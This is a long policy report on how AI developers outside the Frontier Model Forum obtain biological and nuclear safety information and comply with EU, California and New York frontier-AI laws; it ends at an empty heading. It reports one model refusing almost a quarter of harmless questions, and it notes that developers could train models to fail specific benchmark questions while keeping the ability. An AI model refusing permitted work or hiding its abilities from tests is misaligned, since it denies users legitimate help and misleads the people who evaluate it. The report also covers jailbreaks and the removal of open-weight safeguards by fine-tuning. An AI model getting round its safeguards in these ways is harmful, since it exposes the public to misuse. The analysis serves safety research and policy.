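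The White House explicitly excluded open models from a newer voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which officials showed to AI companies on August 4, 2026. The framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that these capabilities are cyber ones, so the framework has little direct bearing on who receives biological information.

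The exclusion spares open-weight developers a government review that could delay a release. The framework also states that it places no restrictions on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But these developers miss whatever reviewers would have told them about their models. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering an extension to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

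Closed-model developers outside the meeting had a different problem, because the White House planned to share the framework's details with only a select group of companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The public and much of the industry didn't know which models it covered, what thresholds it used or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. The administration could have a security reason for hiding test questions or exact thresholds, since either might help someone misuse a model, but that reason applies much less to the rules on who may take part.

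Politics may also influence access to CAISI. In spring 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware cited a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had no permanent legal basis as of May, so a future administration could change its partners or close it without asking Congress.

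## What must a developer know to comply with the law, and can it learn this outside the Forum?

A developer outside the Frontier Model Forum can probably comply with the main AI safety laws of the European Union, California and New York by using public information and hiring experts. None of the three laws specifies a test that only Forum members have. The European rules cost more to follow because the developer of a very capable model must test it for biological and nuclear dangers to a high standard. The two American laws mainly require large companies to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

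### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws use training compute as their first filter. Training compute is the number of elementary calculations, called floating-point operations, used to train the model.

| Law | Training compute | Company size | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Any | August 2, 2025 |
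| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 1, 2027 |

A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (short pieces of text), then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but only about an eighth of the American one.

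Under the AI Act, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which put it in the category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission can also add an equally capable model that used less compute, according to the European Commission's annotated *Article 51*. That power matters because compute is an imperfect guide to capability. LexisNexis reported that recent developments have led people to question whether it is the most reliable one.

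Legislators amended two of the laws in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, simplified parts of the AI Act, but the consolidated text of July 27 keeps the 10²⁵ presumption. New York made larger changes to its RAISE Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, introduced the revenue test, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

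Most small developers have few duties under any of these laws. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three basic duties that still apply to the developer of a general-purpose model below the European systemic-risk threshold: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. A developer that releases such a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the documentation. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, this exemption doesn't cover models in the systemic-risk category, so an open-weight developer above the threshold has the same duties as a closed one.

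Mistral is the clearest case of a mid-sized company that has these duties without belonging to the Forum. Epoch AI estimated that training Mistral Large 2 took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to LexisNexis. Mistral released the model in July 2024, so it has until August 2, 2027 to bring it into compliance. That deadline covers models placed on the market before August 2, 2025, according to a European Commission FAQ (2025). Newer models of that size have no grace period. The European rules also apply to foreign companies that place models on the EU market, so a Chinese open-weight developer can fall under them.

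In the United States, the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. xAI, which is outside the Forum, is probably one of them, but a company of that size can pay for its own biologists and tests. Only the European law might require knowledge that a small developer can't afford to produce.

### What the European rules require a developer to find out

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk are general. A developer must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. A company may sign the code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, although following the code is not conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies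 by other adequate means.

Signatories to the code must always assess four risks, including the risk that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The code describes this as a model significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they could do. The definition covers the whole process from design to use, so a developer can't dismiss the risk merely because its model won't design a weapon. A developer whose staff know only biology must still assess nuclear risk.

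For each risk, the company writes scenarios, gathers information, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds protections and repeats the process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this continues until every identified risk is acceptable.

Evaluations must be at least "state of the art" and include some open-ended probing. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, at least as well as the misusers in the company's scenarios could. For an open-weight model, this would normally mean training it further during the tests, because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. The test team needs relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

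Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. The code exempts a company that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

That last requirement puts developers with poor information at a disadvantage. A signatory can proceed only if the risk is acceptable after allowing a safety margin, and the margin must reflect the possibility that its tests missed something. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one has a precise biological test and the other has only a crude one. The second company needs a wider margin, so to comply with the code it may have to hold back a model that the first can release.

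Before releasing the model, the company sends a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report includes the test results, the methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company may remove material only where national security law requires it. If necessary to assess or reduce the risk, the company also publishes a summary that leaves out details that would weaken its protections. The AI Office therefore receives much of what the Forum's reporting tiers keep from the public.

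### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to write, carry out and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. As enacted, its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, if that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says companies must also disclose how they define and assess their risk thresholds and report certain safety incidents. The incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025).

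New York's law is similar. Davis Polk describes two levels of duty, the heavier of which requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, notes that the act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the requirements could become more specific after January.

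These laws leave the choice of test to the developer. A company could comply by writing a modest framework and following it, even if its biological test was weaker than those Forum members use. Better information would help it write a more useful framework, but it can write one without it. The main legal risk is promising more than it can do, because it must carry out any test it commits to.

SB 53 also set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform meant to widen access to AI research. CalCompute could eventually make it cheaper for some small developers to run tests, but it wouldn't provide the test questions.

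### Help for smaller firms in Europe

The European code offers small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps several concessions. In EU law an SME has fewer than 250 employees and a small mid-cap fewer than 750, with further limits on turnover or assets. These companies may give less detail in their risk reports and may assign oversight of risk to one board member instead of the committee a larger company would need. They may also contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources" for outside evaluations and for monitoring a model after release.

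The offer of support is the only concession that could give a small company better information about threats; the others reduce paperwork. But the code doesn't specify whether "resources" includes money, contacts, test sets or threat models, and it doesn't oblige the AI Office to provide any of them. A small firm must still meet the same standard for biological testing as Google, although the code says in general terms that the effort should be proportionate to the risk.

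Two other provisions help companies whose models are behind the frontier, whatever their size. One lets a company skip outside evaluation for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have since been through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know the reference model well enough to have assessed it itself, which is easy for its own older models but difficult for a rival's.

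The second provision waives the code's security requirements for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. Guarding the weaker model would achieve little, since thieves could download the better one. Neither provision helps an open-weight developer with an unusually capable new model, the kind of developer that most needs threat information.

### Tests that an outsider can obtain

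Public question sets are the easiest to get. The best known for this purpose is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology. Anyone can download it and run it in an afternoon. The questions test hazardous knowledge indirectly and leave out the most dangerous details.

Such sets have serious limits. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, gave three reasons why existing benchmarks measure only part of the risk, one of which is that an average score can hide a dangerous cluster of abilities. A model that fails 75 per cent of the questions about practical skills would get a reassuringly low score, yet the 25 per cent it answers correctly could cover one dangerous task almost completely.

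Ackerman and colleagues also argued that WMDP concentrates on sophisticated threats, even though less skilled attackers are more likely to make an attempt and have more to gain from a model's help. Finally, existing question sets tend to leave out the non-biological parts of an attack, such as planning. A developer that relied on WMDP alone would struggle to show the AI Office that its testing was state of the art.

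Public questions also end up in training data. A model may then score well because it was trained on the answers, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. A developer could also make its model look safer than it is by training it to refuse or fail those particular questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

Two restricted benchmarks could fill some of the gaps. One is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the set of 322 questions that safety teams can request. A commercial developer with such a team appears to qualify whether or not it belongs to the Forum. But SecureBio has to trust the applicant, and a company of five people may not have anyone it can plausibly call a safety team. The test also covers only virology.

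The second benchmark, by Ackerman and colleagues at Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, concerns bacteria. They divided a biological threat into broad categories of activity, then into elements, tasks, the questions an attacker might have about each task, and the prompts a tester would type. Because every prompt belongs to a task, a developer can see where in the process its model helps most and decide what to protect first. They aimed for questions that conventional searches can't answer, so that a good score would indicate uplift.

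A paper describing this structure is public, but the roughly 1,000 prompts were still awaiting an information-hazard review when the Forum published its annual report. The Forum's list of publications and news up to July 2026 includes no announcement of their release. Nemesys might announce one elsewhere, but a developer should not plan its compliance around getting the prompts.

Neither benchmark covers nuclear weapons. The code's examples of acceptable test methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials". A developer without access to classified information could, for instance, test its model on unclassified nuclear engineering and treat a strong result as a warning. This test would be much weaker than the one Anthropic obtained from the National Nuclear Security Administration.

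### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund paid for both restricted benchmarks. The fund's donors were the Forum's founding companies, Schmidt Sciences, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report*, the first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, some of whom worked on biosafety tests. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund.

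The fund is some evidence against the claim that members keep useful knowledge to themselves, because they helped pay for a virology test that their competitors can request. They also benefit from that openness, since an attack aided by another company's model would damage the whole industry. But outsiders can't count on the fund to keep producing tests. The Frontier Model Forum said it had allocated more than $10 million of the $12 million, leaving less than $2 million, which it plans to spend on narrowly defined research projects.

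### Frameworks and independent evaluators

A developer outside the Forum can copy a complete sample safety framework without permission or payment. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, put one based on the European code into the public domain in August 2025. The November version covers the code's four risks and explains how to decide when a risk is unacceptable. The large developers' published policies and system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models, show how other companies have addressed the same topics.

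A template can't contain a company's test results or its reasons for thinking that a risk is acceptable. A small company could download METR's framework in a minute but need months to carry out the commitments in it.

Outside evaluators can do part of that work. Some are private organisations, such as SecureBio, that sign confidentiality agreements and can test a developer's model on restricted questions, then tell the developer how it performed without sharing the questions. This is probably the best way for a developer outside the Forum to benefit from confidential material, if an evaluator has time and the developer can pay.

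Government testers are harder to engage. In an account of its first year, UK AISI said it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, so a mid-sized developer whose model is several months behind the leaders may be a low priority. This focus is a sensible use of public money if the aim is to discover new dangers early, but it leaves out companies whose models are only now reaching abilities that the leaders' models have already shown.

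### A worked example

Suppose a European company with 200 employees and a turnover of €40 million trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and plans to publish the weights. If it rents chips at $2 an hour and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training costs about $17 million. The company counts as an SME, but its model exceeds the European compute threshold. It has signed the code, does not belong to the Forum and has no earlier model of similar ability to use as a safe reference.

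| | Legal duty under the code | Public source | Restricted source | Remaining gap | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Write CBRN scenarios and model how harm could occur | The Forum's briefs; Ackerman and colleagues' published structure | Full threat models in trusted networks | A detailed model that experts have checked | Lowers quality, raises cost |
| Evaluation | Run state-of-the-art tests and involve outside evaluators | WMDP and other open sets | Virology Capabilities Test; bacterial prompts; members' own tests | A broad biological test and any strong nuclear one | Raises cost |
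| Threshold | Set measurable tiers and justify them | Members' published policies; METR's framework | Members' unpublished results | An agreed score that signals danger | Lowers quality |
| Safeguard | Use protections that withstand attack, given how the company releases the model | The Forum's list of mitigations; academic research | Members' filters and classifier data; nuclear indicators | Tested filters for hazardous training data | Raises cost |
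| Incident report | Report serious incidents to the AI Office within set periods | The code's list of required contents | Warnings that members exchange | Knowledge of how people use downloaded copies | Lowers quality |

The company can start its threat model with literature reviews, web searches and expert interviews, which the code lists as acceptable ways to gather information. It could combine the attacker profile that the Forum reprinted from Anthropic with the stages in the Forum's taxonomy, then hire a biosecurity consultant to check for mistakes. The result would probably be less accurate than a threat model built on members' findings about where AI helps attackers most. For nuclear risk, it might be little more than an outline. The code requires state-of-the-art methods, but it doesn't require every company to have classified knowledge.

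Testing would take the most money and time. The company would first run open benchmarks and ask SecureBio for the virology test. If it then advertised for outside evaluators for 20 business days and gave them another 20 to work, that would take eight weeks, plus any time needed to fix problems. A Forum member with evaluators already under contract could start at once. The company couldn't afford a laboratory study with 150 volunteers, but the code lists such studies as only one possible method.

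A refusal from SecureBio wouldn't put the company in breach, since it could commission other questions from virologists. If no suitable evaluator responded to its call, it could use the exception for failed searches. More seriously, it would later have to add a wider safety margin for what its tests might have missed, and could then be unable to justify a release even if it had followed the procedure carefully.

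Setting the threshold is mostly a drafting problem. The code requires tiers that the company can measure, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. Copying a phrase such as "significant help to novices" from a member's policy isn't enough, because the company has to say what result would count as significant. Forum members haven't agreed on a score, but they have more results to compare with their own, so an outsider's threshold is more likely to be too high or too low.

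The safeguard is the only item in the table that the company might be unable to achieve at all. The model's protections must withstand attacks such as further training, and the company can't add new ones to downloaded copies. If the company's tests show a dangerous level of biological ability that it can't reliably remove, the code prohibits it from publishing the weights. More information from members could reduce the cost of filtering the training data, but it wouldn't remove this obstacle. Meta or OpenAI would face the same obstacle if they released the same model.

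The company needs almost no confidential knowledge to report an incident. It must send an initial report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in someone's death, or within 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. The report describes, to the best of the company's knowledge, what happened, the harm, the model's role and its own response. The company must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

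The period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. That may be long after the event, because the company can't see what people do with downloaded copies. The code suggests watching public forums, media and police reports. Forum membership would be of limited use here, since other companies can't see those copies either.

None of the five gaps therefore makes it impossible to comply without the Forum's information. Testing and safeguards become more expensive, and the company's threat model, thresholds and incident reports are likely to be worse than a member's. The company has no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act because its model is below the American compute threshold.

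### Could confidential methods raise the legal standard?

The best argument against this conclusion is that the "state of the art" could advance without outsiders knowing. The code defines best practice as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology beyond that. Forum members make up a large share of those providers. If they develop a much better biological test in confidence, a regulator might judge our European company's methods outdated even though the company had no way of knowing they were.

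The code doesn't specify whether an unpublished method counts. Under a strict reading, companies would have to use techniques nobody has told them about, which would be hard to reconcile with the code's allowance for a company's size and capacity. The AI Office could more reasonably judge a developer by the methods a careful search would have turned up. Until the office explains its view or a court rules, non-members face a legal risk that members largely avoid.

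The AI Office will be able to see the difference, because signatories among the Forum's members must send it their methods and results. It must keep their secrets, so it can't simply forward one company's test to another. But it can tell developers about a new danger in general terms, and the code requires signatories to consider such information when they identify risks.

Sharing information can also create duties for the companies that receive it. Under the code, a near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. A signatory may have to update its risk report after a near miss involving a similar model, even a competitor's. If one Forum member warns the others that its model almost helped someone obtain a dangerous pathogen, those with similar models may have to reconsider whether their own risks are acceptable and report their conclusions to the AI Office. Our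 European company, which never received the warning, would have no such duty until it learned of the event some other way, so it would remain in compliance even if its model had the same fault.

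## Do developers outside the Forum have weaker safeguards because they lack information?

Lack of information probably explains only a small part of the difference in safeguards. Developers outside the Forum tend to release models that answer more dangerous biology questions. But the gap between closed and open-weight models is much larger than the gap between members and non-members, and models from a single company can differ just as widely.

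A developer outside the Forum could have weak safeguards because it doesn't know which biological questions are dangerous or where its protections fail. Or it may know this but have little reason to pay for protections that annoy its customers. It may also release open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's filters and monitoring. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern.

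| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Missing information | Members' models refuse more than non-members' models of the same type, and one company's models all do about equally well |
| Weak incentives | Large differences among members, among one company's models, and from month to month |
| Technical limits of open weights | Closed models do better than open-weight ones whoever makes them, and users can easily remove open-weight safeguards |

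### Comparing the four groups

The most useful comparison is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from SecureBio, the group that built the Virology Capabilities Test. *BioTIER* tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 expert-written questions. A careful model should refuse 398 of them, which concern either the most dangerous knowledge or research that only verified scientists should get help with. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, although some are close to what it should refuse.

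The researchers asked each question ten times and did not try to trick the models. If a company's filters blocked a question, the researchers counted that as a refusal. Otherwise, three other models voted on whether the answer contained what the user had asked for, and these models agreed about 96 per cent of the time. The score measures how often a model withholds an answer, not whether the answers it gives are correct or would help anyone cause harm.

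The table gives the share of the 398 dangerous questions that each model refused. Where it shows two figures, the second comes from a retest on July 2, 2026.

| Group | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Members, closed | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 96.4% | Claude Opus 4.8: 94.9%, then 95.0%; GPT-5.5: 67.2%, then 52.3%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 45.5%, then 73.5% |
| Members, open-weight | GPT-oss 120B: 47.1% | GPT-oss 20B: 37.1%; Llama 3.3 70B: under 30% |
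| Non-members, closed | Grok 4.20: 80.2%, then 68.0% | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning: 77.3% |
| Non-members, open-weight | GLM-5.2: 33.4% | Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro: under 30%; DeepSeek-V3.1: 5.6% |

Mistral is hard to place in the table because it publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed. All three of its models scored between 9 and 10 per cent, so it makes little difference which group they go in.

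If we compare the best first-round result in each group, closed models lead open-weight ones by 49 percentage points among Forum members and 47 among non-members. Members lead non-members by 16 points among closed models and 14 among open-weight ones. On this crude measure, the gap between closed and open-weight models is about three times the gap between members and non-members.

Even the smaller gap depends on a few companies. Among closed models, the members' lead comes entirely from Anthropic. In the first round of tests, Grok 4.20 from xAI, which isn't a Forum member, refused more dangerous questions than any model from OpenAI or Google. Mistral isn't a member either, and its models scored about 70 points lower than Grok, so exclusion from the Forum can't explain the difference between the two companies.

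Reflection AI, a start-up outside the Forum, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026, and SecureBio's comparison doesn't include it. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answers 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. These figures come from the company's own tests and average over several kinds of harm, so they can't be compared with the SecureBio scores. But they suggest that a newcomer without access to the Forum's channel can train an open-weight model to avoid answering most harmful requests.

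Some of the evidence fits the information explanation better. Google's models scored about 9 to 12 per cent in the Gemini 2.5 series and 45 to 54 per cent in the next generation. OpenAI's scored 11 to 26 per cent in the GPT-4 series and 47 to 73 per cent in the GPT-5 series. Both companies signed the Forum's information-sharing agreement in March 2025, so what they learned from other members may have helped. However, OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, already scored about as well as most of the GPT-5 models, so OpenAI evidently knew how to train a model to refuse these questions before the agreement existed.

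The sample is too small to answer the question. It includes only four of the Forum's six members, because Marshall and colleagues didn't test models from Amazon or Microsoft. Four of the six non-members are Chinese, so a difference that looks like the effect of membership could come from different laws, customers or priorities. The Forum also asks applicants for a record of safety work, so its members might have had stronger safeguards even if the Forum had never existed.

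Companies may also receive information privately. For example, xAI has an agreement with CAISI and may have learned about dangerous questions from the government. Grok's score therefore shows that a company can do fairly well outside the Forum, but not that it can do so without restricted information.

### The government's test of GLM-5.2

American government testers found a similar gap between closed American models and open-weight Chinese ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

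CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no added filters, but it tested the American models as ordinary customers would use them, with classifiers switched on. The American models therefore had classifiers in addition to refusal training, the only protection GLM-5.2 had. The comparison fairly reflects what users would encounter, but it doesn't show how well each company trained its model to refuse. Some of the gap comes from the missing filter, and more information could not have helped GLM-5.2's developer enforce one on copies that users run themselves.

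CAISI also noted that people can remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether. Its results show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 by typing questions, so they understate the risk from someone willing to modify the model.

### Differences within one company

A company presumably has the same information when it trains two models in the same year, so missing information is unlikely to explain differences between them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41 per cent of the dangerous questions, while the company's larger models from the same generation refused just over 90 per cent. Marshall and colleagues attribute this gap to Anthropic's decision to reserve its strictest protections for its most capable models. That policy is sensible if the smaller model is less dangerous, but it also shows that a company can choose not to protect a model even when it knows how.

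The July retest gives more evidence of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28 points within weeks, when Google began blocking questions before they reached the model. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 lost 15 points and Grok 4.20 lost 12. OpenAI probably changed a setting or a policy, though it could also have made a mistake. It is unlikely to have lost its knowledge of which questions are dangerous.

The commercial cost of strict safeguards helps to explain such choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more dangerous questions than any other model, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions. A company that sells to biologists could lose customers by being as strict as Anthropic. But the cost isn't always high, since Gemini 3.1 Pro became much safer in July with almost no change in how it handled harmless questions.

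UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about incentives from testing models released up to October 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of dangerous request, for every system it tested. Some systems took much longer to jailbreak than others, and the institute said the difference was "usually driven by how much company effort and resource" went into the defences. This supports the view that willingness and money matter more than secret knowledge. However, UK AISI could see how hard each company had worked more easily than what each company knew.

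A small company may want good safeguards but be unable to afford them. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. But investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, so it could probably have raised money to hire more biologists if it had wanted them.

The clearest sign of missing information in the SecureBio study affects both Forum members and outsiders. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous theme, which SecureBio has not publicly named. That theme accounted for more than 40 per cent of the dangerous questions that the four strictest Claude models answered. The companies either didn't realise the theme was dangerous or judged it less dangerous than SecureBio's experts did. If they didn't realise, the Forum's channel had not yet fixed the problem for its own members.

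### Why open-weight safeguards come off

An open-weight developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, as Reflection did, but it can't stop users from removing those refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a small number of harmful examples can undo the training. One skilled team could remove the refusals and publish the altered model for people with no technical skill to download.

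Forum members face the problem of users stripping out safeguards as much as anyone. This also weakens incentives, because a developer may see little point in paying for protections that users can remove. Safeguards still have some value, because most users never modify a model, and a refusal can stop a casual misuser or someone who asks for something dangerous without realising it.

### Filtering the training data

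A developer can avoid much of this problem by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. The most thorough public study of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and UK AISI, neither of which is a Forum member. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed.

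For safety, the researchers worked with a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge, covering subjects such as dual-use virology. They had a language model draw up a list of warning terms from 24,453 scientific documents. A simple program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms and flagged about 8.4 per cent of the main training set. The strict filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents, so it removed 5 per cent of that stage's documents instead of 9.4 per cent.

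The filtering was cheap. It took 80 chips a day and a half, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour, and used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. The models were trained on 550 billion tokens of text. If the cost is proportional to the amount of text, a company training on 20 trillion tokens would pay about $210,000, just over 1 per cent of the $17 million training bill of the hypothetical European company whose legal duties we discussed earlier.

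The researchers tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the public benchmark. They found that a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also gave the models 1,076 questions in a harder format that didn't show the alternatives side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed their scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

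The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models remained resistant to relearning it throughout. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Some fail even when a well-meaning user trains the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, but the filtered models regained none of the knowledge from such training.

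O'Brien and colleagues cautioned that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They thought the main obstacle for someone trying to misuse a model would be finding good text to train on, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle would deter an amateur but not a well-funded group with its own scientists.

The study also found that filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for instance through a search tool. They did well on 1,000 questions that each came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, reduced the problem, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the relevant text. Someone who already has the text may gain little from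 the model, though, since they could read it themselves.

Another limit is the size of the models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, compared with about 500 billion for Beam. They also handled only text and were weaker than other open models of the same size. A larger model may be better at inferring the removed material from what the filter left in, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless-looking data.

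O'Brien and colleagues also tested teaching a model false information, a version of an experimental idea on the Forum's list. They found no convincing benefit over filtering, and the training often increased the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects. Because the study is public, anyone outside the Forum could learn from it that the idea might backfire.

### Biological models, and OpenAI's worst-case test

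Filtering training data seems to work less well for specialised models that process DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports tests of Evo 2, whose developers had left some hazardous data out of its training. The researchers found that misusers might be able to recover the missing abilities, in some cases without retraining the model. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

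Only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international report of that name. A lack of confidential information can't be the main reason for weak safeguards, because most developers haven't adopted the measures that are already public. However, some of those measures don't transfer easily to biological tools. The Forum noted in 2025 that researchers had only theorised about refusals and monitoring for these tools, partly because nobody is sure what a dangerous output from them looks like.

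Before releasing its open-weight model GPT-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm it could do in the worst case by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. In biology, it may have been slightly more capable than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

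Any developer can copy the practice of attacking its own model before release. To copy the biological part well, it would also need realistic tasks related to creating a threat, like those OpenAI put together for the study. The comparison with other open-weight models is also weak, because if every developer argues that its model adds only a little to what is already available, the total risk can rise a long way without any single release looking dangerous. Tse and colleagues raise this concern and recommend that developers periodically check whether small increases have added up.

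### Is the important knowledge already public?

Most of the general methods are public. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and trained models, so other developers can inspect, run and adapt their filter for training data. When the study came out in August 2025, several large companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. At that point, an outsider could learn more about filtering from public research than from anything Forum members had published.

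The Forum also relies on this research. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) discussed possible nuclear safeguards and linked to *Deep Ignorance* as its example of removing information from models, but noted that the effectiveness of such filtering was still an open question. This suggests that public researchers were close to the state of the art, though members may have better methods in private.

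The public research doesn't include a good description of the material to remove. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filter removed. They also used an existing benchmark as their target, so they never had to decide which real biological knowledge is too dangerous for a model to learn. A company filtering training data for a much more capable model would have to decide this.

Some companies have had expert help with this decision. SecureBio reports in its *2025 in Review* that it gave unnamed AI developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, and that these directly informed the design of several frontier models. This is the best evidence that restricted biological information has improved safeguards in practice. But the information came from an independent non-profit, and a developer doesn't have to join the Forum to work with one.

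SecureBio also offers its refusal questions to AI developers who request them and pass vetting, according to its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. A developer outside the Forum could use them to find out which dangerous themes its model fails to recognise, including the one that nearly every company missed. It would still have to fix the problem itself, and the questions don't yet cover chemical or nuclear weapons.

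Nobody seems to have the answers to some questions. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established which training material produces which abilities. If Forum members don't know this either, developers outside the Forum aren't at a disadvantage on this question.

Lack of information explains weaker safeguards much better for nuclear weapons than for biology, since governments classify the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons. But a company's choices still matter. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports expert-level biology as the area of highest concern, but xAI didn't test the model's nuclear or radiological abilities, citing existing controls on proliferation as a reason. It could have run rough tests on unclassified nuclear engineering without anyone's permission.

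### What an outside developer reports

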